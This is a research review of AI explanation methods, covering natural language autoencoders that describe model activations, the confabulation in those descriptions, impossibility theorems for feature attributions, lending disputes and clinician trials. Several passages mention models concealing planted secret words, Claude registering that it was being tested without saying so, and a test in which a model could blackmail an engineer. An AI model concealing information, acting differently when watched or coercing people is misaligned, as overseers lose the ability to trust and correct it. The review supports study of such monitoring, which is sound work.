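Readers can check some claims in a description against the text the target model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Opus 4.6 and found that accuracy fell as claims became more specific. The text supported 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of those that named a person or thing, and 24% of those about details such as quotations. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to tell true claims from false ones.

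*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines the four explainers that Anthropic released for open models. A language model compared each claim in the explainers' descriptions with the source text. In a separate test, the same model received only the description and had to identify properties of the text, such as its topic, and pick the true continuation from ten options.

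| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Text properties identified | Continuation identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

A description of a model's activations can be mostly wrong and still useful. In one example, the source text gave a musician's stage name and real name. The description was right that the passage was about someone's real name, but it included several invented names. Such a description is enough to pick the right continuation from ten options, but it would be dangerous to treat the names as facts.

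When Lek and colleagues retrained explainers by the same method, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. They attribute part of the problem to the reward, which depends only on how much a description improves the single best guess at the activation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows it to east or west is informative, but the average of those two directions is still zero, so the best guess doesn't improve and the description gets no reward. Their variant, Flow-NLA, rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations. On Gemma-3-12B, it cut unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% to 60.8%, and the descriptions were about as useful.

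Lek and colleagues also cite an experiment showing that reconstruction depends little on whether the explanations are true. The researchers trained two explainers for Qwen2.5-7B. One had the normal warm start. For the other's warm start, they had Claude write false statements loosely related to each text. After full training, the fraction of variance explained was 0.70 for the normal explainer and 0.68 for the one with the false start, although 99.3% of the latter's claims were implausible, meaning untrue of the text. Only 7.6% of the normal explainer's claims were plausible by the end, down from 21% after the warm start.

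The false starting summaries were still partly accurate, because Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. That may explain much of the score, since an explainer whose starting summaries covered only the end of the text reached 0.67. Training can remove a false statement that appears in every summary, because it doesn't help to tell activations apart, but a false statement that varies with the text can survive. When the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting summary, it soon disappeared from the descriptions.

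Rewarding true claims directly can make descriptions vague, as Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* when they used the reward throughout training. For a notice about a Korean language event, the ordinary explainer named the wrong universities, while the one trained for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation". Using the reward only in a short final phase made claims more accurate with much less vagueness.

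### Unsupported by the text, true of the activation

All these error rates measure descriptions against the text, which is the only thing anyone can check directly. But an activation can contain information that the text doesn't. In the secret-word experiment, for example, an explainer's claim that a model was concealing the word "moon" could be right even though the text would not support it. Similarly, when the descriptions first mentioned "rabbit", the word was not in the couplet. So some of the 76% of claims that the text doesn't support may still be true of the activation.

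Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions of a model's activations can contain information that the model cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book, or a writer's native language, using 32 wordings. Qwen was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Some of this improvement could come from inferences by the model that wrote the descriptions, because that model was first trained on summaries by a stronger model. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen on the same tasks from the text alone.

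Still, some claims are clearly wrong. One description of the couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text and has no obvious connection to rabbits. A reader who sees that phrase next to a claim about the planned rhyme cannot tell from the wording which one reflects the activation.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a benchmark, CHIVE, that tests whether a description helps someone predict what the target will do, rather than judging the description against the text. An AI investigator looks for odd behaviour in real conversations, edits the prompt, and collects 30 new responses to measure the effect. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one.

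Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour. It always saw the conversation, and in some cases could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a tool that lists active internal features. None of the three tools improved its predictions for either target model, and the result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of the autoencoder's outputs identified that part of the prompt as the cause. A doctor who wants to know why a model chose a diagnosis needs an explanation that makes this connection.

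The benchmark, as its creators acknowledge, covers only behaviour that someone can explain by editing a prompt, where the tools are least necessary. The tools have worked better on models with planted secrets, which stand out because nothing in the prompt accounts for them. A lender's model that gives too much weight to a postcode is more like the benchmark's cases, because the postcode is visible in the application.

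### How much confidence to attach

An unreliable explainer could be more useful if it signalled when it was likely to be wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested five ways to get such a signal from four oracles on the secret-word task. Asking an oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right on only 22% of samples.

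The researchers got better confidence estimates by asking the same question 20 times and using the share of the most common answer than by asking the oracle how confident it was. In one pair of samples where the secret word was "blue", an oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but repetition gave 75% to the right one and 10% to the wrong one. Making the oracle choose from a list of the 20 possible words worked best. Accuracy rose from 22–43% to 53–65%, and at least nine in ten of the most confident half of the answers were correct.

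A hospital could use the same forced-choice method by listing the findings in a patient's record and asking the explainer which one the activation reflects most strongly. But it would need cases where someone already knew the answer to check whether 80% confidence meant 80% accuracy. Torrielli and colleagues had such cases because the secret words were planted. Repeating the question would not by itself reveal an explainer that gave the same textbook reason every time.

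### Leads to follow up

The results support using these descriptions to decide what to test. The descriptions are much weaker evidence for a particular decision, especially when the claim is specific and appears only once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly advise reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming them by other methods.

Descriptions, like heat maps, are stronger evidence in aggregate than individually. In one safety test, Anthropic found signs in the descriptions that Claude had registered that it was being tested in 16% of transcripts, though Claude never mentioned this. The same signs appeared in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, and rewriting test prompts to look more realistic generally reduced them. The comparison between test transcripts and ordinary conversations cannot establish what happened in any one conversation, but it can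 hold even if many descriptions are wrong, provided errors are about equally common in both groups.

If a sample of descriptions never mentions a patient's ethnicity, that is also only weak evidence that the model did not use it. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, suspicion appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own written reasoning, because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every activation in a long medical record would be impractical.

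If a description mentions ethnicity, the auditor can remove ethnicity from the record and run the model again. A full CHIVE investigation includes 10 to 15 such experiments and costs about $2 in fees for the investigating model.

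## How much an explanation can tell anyone about the model

An auditor who removes ethnicity from one patient's record and reruns the model learns how the model responds to that change for that patient. Most readers hope to learn something more general from an explanation. A refused borrower wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor wants to know whether the model would treat the next patient the same way. Several theorems limit what anyone can conclude about such cases, even from an error-free explanation.

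### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a score of 0.4, and approval takes a score of 0.5. The explanation is the gradient, which shows how fast the score rises with income. Here it is 0.2 for every extra ten thousand a year. If *t* is the extra income in tens of thousands, the applicant might reasonably expect the score to follow

0.4 + 0.2*t*.

On that line the score reaches 0.5 at *t* = 0.5, so anything above an extra 5,000 would secure the loan. But the lender's model might really be

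0.4 + 0.2*t* − 0.4*t*².

This curve has the same score and slope at *t* = 0, so its explanation is identical. It peaks at 0.425 when *t* = 0.25 and then falls, so no raise would get this applicant the loan. The gradient is exactly right for both models at the applicant's present income, but the applicant cannot use it to tell the models apart.

The lender could help by also disclosing how quickly the slope can change. If it changes by at most β for every extra ten thousand, the score can't fall below 0.4 + 0.2*t* − β*t*²/2. With β = 0.1, the raise needed to reach 0.5 is between about 4,500 and 5,900. With β = 0.2, an extra 10,000 is just enough in the worst case. With any larger β, such as the curved model's 0.8, there may be no raise that works.

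### What an explanation can rule out

Günther and colleagues build a general definition on the same idea. Let *F* be the set of all models that the lender might be using, as far as the applicant knows. Once the applicant *x*₀ learns the output *f*(*x*₀), only the models that give that output remain:

*F_predict* = {*g* in *F* : *g*(*x*₀) = *f*(*x*₀)}.

The explanation *E*(*f*, *x*₀) narrows the set further, to the models that would also have produced the same explanation:

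*F_explain* = {*g* in *F_predict* : *E*(*g*, *x*₀) = *E*(*f*, *x*₀)}.

Consider a random sample *S* of other applicants. Each model in *F_predict* or *F_explain* assigns them a pattern of outputs. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that *F_explain* allows fewer patterns on *S* than *F_predict* does. In other words, it has to rule out at least one way the model might have treated other applicants.

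An explanation can rule out some models without meeting this standard, even though the standard seems very low. The gradient of a decision tree is zero almost everywhere, because a tree's output stays constant between its splits. An applicant who learns that the gradient is zero can rule out any tree that splits at exactly their income. But for any list of other applicants, the remaining trees can still produce every pattern of outputs that was possible before. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation non-trivial but uninformative.

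The proofs cover four kinds of explanation: gradients, SHAP values, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is a simple rule that covers the applicant, such as "income below 30,000 and at least one missed payment", together with the rule's precision, which is the share of people fitting it who get the same decision.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
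| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | There are limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |

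The result is least obvious for SHAP, because SHAP uses the model's outputs for many cases besides the applicant's. Each of those cases mixes at least one of the applicant's exact values with other values, and the only other thing that affects the SHAP values is the model's average output. A tree of unlimited depth can put every other applicant on a list into a separate tiny box that contains none of these mixed cases. It can then approve or refuse those people in any combination without changing the first applicant's SHAP values. The proof assumes that inputs vary continuously. Many real applicants share exact values, such as zero missed payments, so the result may be too pessimistic for some loan data.

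SHAP can be uninformative even where it is exactly right. If a model adds up a separate effect for each input, SHAP recovers every effect exactly. But if the effect of income can jump at any point, knowing the exact effect at an income of 40,000 places no limit on the effect at 41,000. Limiting a decision tree's depth solves this problem. A tree that checks at most three conditions per applicant, for example, has at most eight possible outputs, so its output for one applicant restricts what it can output for others.

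A counterfactual has a similar weakness. A borrower who learns that an extra 5,000 of income would have been enough knows the decision only at that income, and not with an extra 6,000. In one of Günther and colleagues' illustrations, a random forest's decision changes back a very short distance from the counterfactual. More disclosure would help here too. If the score at the higher income is 0.52, and the lender guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per 10,000 of income, then the borrower would be approved at any income within 2,000 of that one.

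Two kinds of explanation remain informative even for very complex models. An anchor without exceptions determines the model's decision for everyone who fits its rule. A counterfactual known to be the nearest shows that no smaller change would have changed the decision, but lenders' search programs usually can't guarantee that they have found the nearest one.

For the complex models in the table, Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative in their sense, as long as any anchors among them do not overlap. This matters for auditors who average SHAP values over thousands of applicants and treat the average as a description of the whole model.

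### Better than guessing?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether feature scores help people with two tasks. The first is telling whether raising an input would raise or lower the model's output, which someone refused a loan needs to know. The second is telling whether the output responds to an input at all, which a developer might ask about a watermark on an X-ray.

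Their theorem covers every method with two properties. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and its average over the reference cases. And if the model only adds up separate effects, the score for each input must depend on that input's effect alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Suppose someone uses such a score to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour near one case. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the probability of correctly saying that it is absent. For the worst models in the class,

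sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1. The theorem applies to any class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, and most neural networks meet that condition.

If a model's only input is income, income's SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the reference group's average score. With a score of 0.4 and an average of 0.3, it is +0.1. That value would be the same whether the score rises or falls with income around the applicant's level. A SHAP value of zero also does not mean that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials for concluding that patient eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect.

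A worst case might never arise in practice, so the researchers also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x* with *a* drawn at random, they proved that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time at the point they examined. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image, and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing on both tasks in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

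The results for tables are more worrying than those for images, because borrowers and doctors read scores for single inputs. The researchers tested images one pixel at a time, whereas a radiologist looks at a patch of many pixels. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about heat maps than about ranked lists.

### What the theorems leave open

The word "uninformative" can be too harsh in its everyday sense. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 95%, meaning that 95% of the people who fit the rule get the same decision. Günther and colleagues classify it as uninformative for deep trees, because everyone on any particular list might belong to the other 5%. But someone who guessed that decision for a random person who fits the rule would be right 95% of the time. The definition covers only what people can rule out with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave what people could conclude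 with high probability to future research.

The theorems also cover models that no sensible lender would use, such as differentiable functions whose scores swing wildly with every extra dollar of income. Training may rarely produce such models. The theorems don't take this into account, but it gives anyone who knows it a reason to trust an explanation. However, that knowledge has to be about the lender's own model. A lender can easily disclose the depth of a single tree, but may find it much harder to put a useful limit on how sharply a large neural network's output can curve.

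*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features cannot represent some extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It also proves that scores for groups of inputs can represent them, which gives lenders another reason to report related items together.

People who can run the model have a better option than any of these scores. To learn whether the output depends on an input, they can change the input many times and look. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if the output cannot change faster than some known rate *L*. Suppose the input can move by δ, and an effect of size ε or more would matter. After *n* random trials, the probability of detecting such an effect is at least

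1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ,

and there are no false alarms. With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each trial has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, so five trials find it about 92% of the time. If ten inputs can change together, as when a watermark covers ten pixels, it takes roughly 20,000 trials to exceed 90%. The cost rises exponentially with the number of inputs, but 20,000 runs of a typical credit model are cheap. The same limit on *L* would not save SHAP, because the impossibility theorem still holds for models that obey it.

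### Contesting a refusal

An informative explanation may still not help a borrower who thinks the lender has made a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that the philosopher Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, and treats the ability to contest decisions as central to it. But a borrower needs evidence that a refusal was wrong to contest it, and advice about raising their income doesn't provide any because it assumes the refusal was correct.

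Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine whether explanations can supply that evidence. They trained a deep decision tree on 1,000 German credit records and looked for refused applicants who would have been approved if their data had been slightly different. One had asked to borrow 1,344 and would have been approved if they had asked for 1,382. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money makes someone a safer borrower.

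The applicant would understandably feel wronged. The model is clearly poor, since it classified 68% of test cases correctly when 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks. But the explanation doesn't show that this refusal was a mistake, because the approval at 1,382 could be the mistake instead.

Freiesleben and colleagues make the point with a small invented model. Let *x* be an applicant's true probability of repaying, and suppose the lender wants to approve everyone above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2*x* for applicants below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* for the rest. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused, while one at 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. Both should have been refused, though treating two such similar applicants differently looks unfair. Around 0.60, the estimate falls as the true probability rises, which is absurd, yet every applicant between 0.50 and 0.70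 gets the right decision.

A counterfactual, a LIME weight or an anchor that conflicts with common sense proves at most that the model is wrong for some input near the case being explained. Nearly every model is wrong for some inputs, and a lender could accept the criticism without changing the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear more directly on the decision.

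The simplest case is a false entry in the data, such as a court judgment against another person with the same name. The borrower needs to see the data the lender used and have the model rerun with the correct values. If the decision changes, a lender that trusts its model has no reason to defend the refusal. People can also offer evidence the model never considered. If a program flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce early drafts, and a teacher who sees them should reconsider even if the program made the best possible use of its inputs.

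The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights, and different choices can lead to different decisions for the same person. Suppose the lender trains ten models by the same process, and six refuse the applicant while four approve. At least four of the models are wrong, whichever decision is right, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

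This figure describes the training process, not the refusal the applicant received. If the applicant should have been refused, the decision was right no matter how many other models would have approved. The applicant can still object that the outcome depended on a random number, and a lender might respond by sending such cases to a human reviewer. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that training ten models instead of one costs money, and that rerunning the model for applicants may reveal trade secrets. They reply that people cannot effectively contest a decision without such evidence, and that a lender who cannot provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

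None of this evidence requires a feature attribution. A chart might draw a borrower's attention to a false item, but a plain list of the data would do that more reliably.

### When explainers disagree

A lender or hospital can run several explainers on the same decision and may get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used explainers. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal where a bankruptcy appeared as a reason for the refusal in one explanation and as a reason against it in another.

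The data scientists mostly ignored the sizes of the scores, which they considered incomparable across methods. They looked at which inputs came top, in what order, and in which direction each one pointed. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations *A* and *B* have in common:

|top*ₖ*(*A*) ∩ top*ₖ*(*B*)| / *k*.

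Rank agreement is stricter and counts an input only if it has the same position in both lists. Some other measures also require the same direction, and others compare the order of inputs the user chose.

The researchers applied six explainers to models trained on four data sets. In one test, a neural network used seven facts about a defendant to predict whether the COMPAS score would be high or low. Feature agreement for the top five was fairly high, as it almost had to be, because any two sets of five drawn from seven inputs share at least three. The order of the features varied much more. For ten of the fifteen pairs of explainers, the two rankings tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants.

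Explainers generally disagreed more when there were more inputs, and they disagreed at least as much on the neural networks as on logistic regression. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of explainers put fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored whole objects or regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

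Two explainers can give different results without either being wrong. In the loan example, the gradient for income is positive because a slightly higher income would raise the score. If the reference group's average score is 0.5, the SHAP value for income is −0.1, because this applicant's income gives a lower score than the group's incomes do on average. A borrower told only that "income counted against you" cannot tell whether the lender measured the effect of a small change in income or compared the borrower's income with the group's.

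Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in about two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Some gave general reasons, such as a method's theory or how recently it was published. Others preferred whichever explanation matched their intuition, so they chose the more plausible one without checking whether it was faithful. Fourteen participants said they ran into such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more accurate. The sample is small, but it included people whose job is to explain models to clients.

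*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree about them more often. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement alone is weak evidence of faithfulness. The approach would be more valuable if it worked by making the model simpler. All the usual methods describe a linear model correctly, so their agreement about such a model would reflect how it works.

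### When the explaining party has an interest in the answer

A developer who gets six different explanations can investigate them all, but a refused borrower typically gets only one, chosen by the lender. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, in which everyone wants the most useful explanation, from adversarial ones, in which the parties' interests conflict. Debugging and scientific research are cooperative. Medical diagnosis is also cooperative to a degree, since a company that sells a skin-cancer detector wants doctors to use it well. A refused loan is adversarial because the borrower may use the explanation to accuse the lender of discrimination.

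A lender in that position can defend whichever explanation is least awkward without lying, because the choice of explainer and its settings changes the answer, and nothing in the mathematics singles out one answer as the true explanation. The borrower cannot show that another explanation would have been better. Researchers have also shown that providers can produce harmless-looking explanations for a harmful model.

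The two situations are harder to separate than these examples suggest. A lender loses money by refusing people who would have repaid, so it has some reason to help them show that the model was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on such shared interests when they assume that lenders will stand by their own standards, although they acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial. In medicine, a hospital and a patient want the same thing from a diagnosis, but they may want different things from an explanation of it once the patient has been harmed and has hired a lawyer.

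Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of single decisions are pointless or even harmful in adversarial situations. This conclusion is broader than their argument requires. A counterfactual is a definite claim that an independent person could check by running the model once, and a lender that knows someone will check has less freedom to choose its explanation. The argument is strongest for feature scores, where a lender can produce several conflicting lists that can each be a correct output of the method used.

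### What an outside auditor would need

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many decisions and explanations borrowers would have to pool to catch a dishonest lender. The auditor, who could be a regulator or a group of customers, sees the decision and explanation for each applicant in a random set, but cannot run the model.

They treat an explanation for applicant *x* as a pair: a region *Rₓ* of similar applicants, and a simple rule *gₓ* that is supposed to match the model *f* within that region. Anchors have this form, and LIME and gradients do so implicitly. The error of one explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

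*P*(*gₓ*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x′*) | *x′* in *Rₓ*).

The auditor sets a tolerance, such as 10%, and tries to estimate how many applicants received explanations with a larger error. Counting applicants instead of averaging their errors lets the auditor distinguish a lender that misleads a few people badly from one whose explanations are all slightly inaccurate.

The auditor needs to see other people in a rule's region to check the rule, and the regions are often tiny. Suppose a loan model has ten inputs, and each explanation covers people who differ from the applicant by at most 5% of the range on every input. If the inputs are independent and evenly spread, a tenth of the population is close enough on the first input, a hundredth on the first two, and one person in ten billion on all ten. An auditor with a million records would almost certainly find nobody to test the rule on, and so couldn't tell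 whether the lender had made the explanation up.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more data as the regions shrink, and that auditing becomes feasible when the regions are reasonably large. But a lender can't simply enlarge them, because a simple rule that matched the model for everyone could replace the model. A rule that covers only the applicant is never wrong, but it adds no information to the decision. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that for models with many inputs, groups of customers will never be able to audit the explanations if all they have is the explanations and the decisions.

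SHAP falls outside this framework because a list of SHAP values comes with neither a region nor a rule. This is no advantage, because a borrower who compares SHAP values with other people's decisions has no definite prediction to test. Someone with the model and the reference data could recompute the values to check whether the lender reported them honestly, but that would not make the values more informative.

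An auditor therefore needs access to the model itself, and perhaps to its training data. With access to the model, the auditor can run it on invented applicants and create as many test cases as each region requires, instead of waiting for real applicants who fall there. Passing the test is still only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match the model locally and mislead in other ways, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg point out. Bordt and colleagues argue that in most cases the auditor should skip the explanations and test the decisions directly.

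Lenders are likely to resist publishing a valuable model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest appointing a third party with privileged access, who could vouch for the explanations to borrowers who have no reason to trust the lender.

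## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A doctor may have only minutes with a patient and a model's output, whereas a regulator can spend weeks testing a lender's model. For the doctor, an explanation is worth having only if it leads to a better decision. Researchers have tested whether explanations improve decisions in studies of hundreds of clinicians, mostly using written cases or images for which the correct diagnosis was known.

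### Right advice and wrong advice

If doctors who see explained predictions do better than doctors who work alone, the improvement may come entirely from the predictions. To test whether the explanations help, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same predictions without them. They also have to score cases where the model is right separately from cases where it is wrong, because if the model is usually right, anything that makes doctors follow it more often will tend to raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content.

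Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured what advice does without any explanation. They asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant, then showed them an AI's judgment of each lesion and let them revise their own. The researchers had made five of the 24 suggestions wrong. The advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 65%. They gained 3 points on lesions where the advice was right and lost 7 where it was wrong, which gives an average of

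(19 × 3 − 5 × 7) / 24 ≈ 0.9.

If eight of the 24 suggestions had been wrong and the dermatologists had reacted the same way, the AI would have slightly lowered their accuracy.

Küper and colleagues also used two measures from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often doctors switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often doctors kept their answer when it was right at first and the advice was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%.

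The dermatologists under-relied on the AI more often than they over-relied on it, scoring 10.0% on AI reliance and 85.6% on self-reliance. They kept 1,245 wrong answers after seeing right advice and gave up 82 right answers after seeing wrong advice. The researchers counted answers near the middle of the sliding scale as wrong, so some of the 1,245 may have moved towards the advice without reaching the threshold. Accepting every suggestion would have made the dermatologists 79% accurate.

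### Heat maps that should have exposed a biased model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial in the medical journal *JAMA* that varied the quality of AI advice and whether it came with an explanation. The trial included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The researchers randomly assigned 231 of them to see a model's predictions alone and 226 to see the predictions with heat maps as explanations.

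Each clinician worked through nine cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and the clinician judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, to measure their baseline accuracy. Six cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The last case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

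The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density. A heat map like this accurately shows that something is wrong with the model, so the trial tested whether clinicians can use a faithful explanation to reject a bad prediction.

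Baseline accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows changes from baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The quality of the advice mattered far more than the heat maps. With the standard model, clinicians who saw heat maps gained 1.5 points more accuracy than those who did not, but the two intervals overlap so much that chance could easily account for the gap. With the biased model, heat maps reduced the loss of accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That interval is compatible with anything from slight harm to recovering more than half of the lost accuracy, but not with the full recovery that supporters of explanations would have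 hoped for.

Most of the damage came from lower specificity, according to The Hospitalist, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. Jabbour told the magazine that the heat maps were meant to be obvious, with the model "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the condition. The researchers had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions.

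One possible reason they didn't is that a bright patch over bone doesn't show that the model is using age. To reject the prediction, a clinician would have to work out that the model was using bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. The participants were not radiologists, and the researchers acknowledge that other clinicians might have understood the heat maps better. The trial was also a web survey with fairly young participants (median age 34).

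### Two studies in which explanations seemed to help

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a much larger benefit in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group of 24 worked without a language model. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. These are self-explanations, so no second model was involved.

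| Format | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists' gain over control, in points | Radiologists who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points (0.3 to 14.2) compared with the single diagnosis.

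Some of that gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, clinicians' accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this filter also removes the cases where the format could make the most difference. A regression on all the cases that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better advice.

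Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians spot GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list, which may have given radiologists a false sense that it covered every possibility. Radiologists shown the reasoning repeated GPT-4's errors about as often as those shown just the single diagnosis.

The advantage of showing GPT-4's reasoning over showing only a single diagnosis appeared when GPT-4 was right. When its diagnosis was right but its explanation was flawed, 94.0% of radiologists who saw the explanation gave the same diagnosis, compared with 81.2% of those who saw only a single diagnosis. The flaws apparently did not deter radiologists from accepting the diagnosis. However, GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, so these percentages are not directly comparable.

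In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) showed 76 dermatologists 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles, with a classifier's diagnosis of each. The dermatologists later saw the same images and diagnoses again with an explanation that named a feature dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marked where it was. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of moles they got right, rose from 79.9% (77.0% to 82.6%) to 82.7% (80.3% to 85.0%).

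Each image is worth 6.25 percentage points, so the 2.8-point gain is about one extra correct image for every two dermatologists. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They always saw the images without explanations first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing them a second time. The researchers think this unlikely, because studies in radiology suggest that physicians have a poor memory for medical images. But dermatologists can get better at a task without remembering particular images, and only a group that saw the images twice without explanations could show whether that happened here.

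The explanations in this study came from the classifier itself, which has one output for the diagnosis and another for the features. It learned to identify the features from dermatologists' annotations. Because the two outputs are separate, the classifier may not have based its diagnosis on the feature it named. The dermatologists could still check that feature against the image, and a correctly named feature is evidence about the lesion regardless of how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

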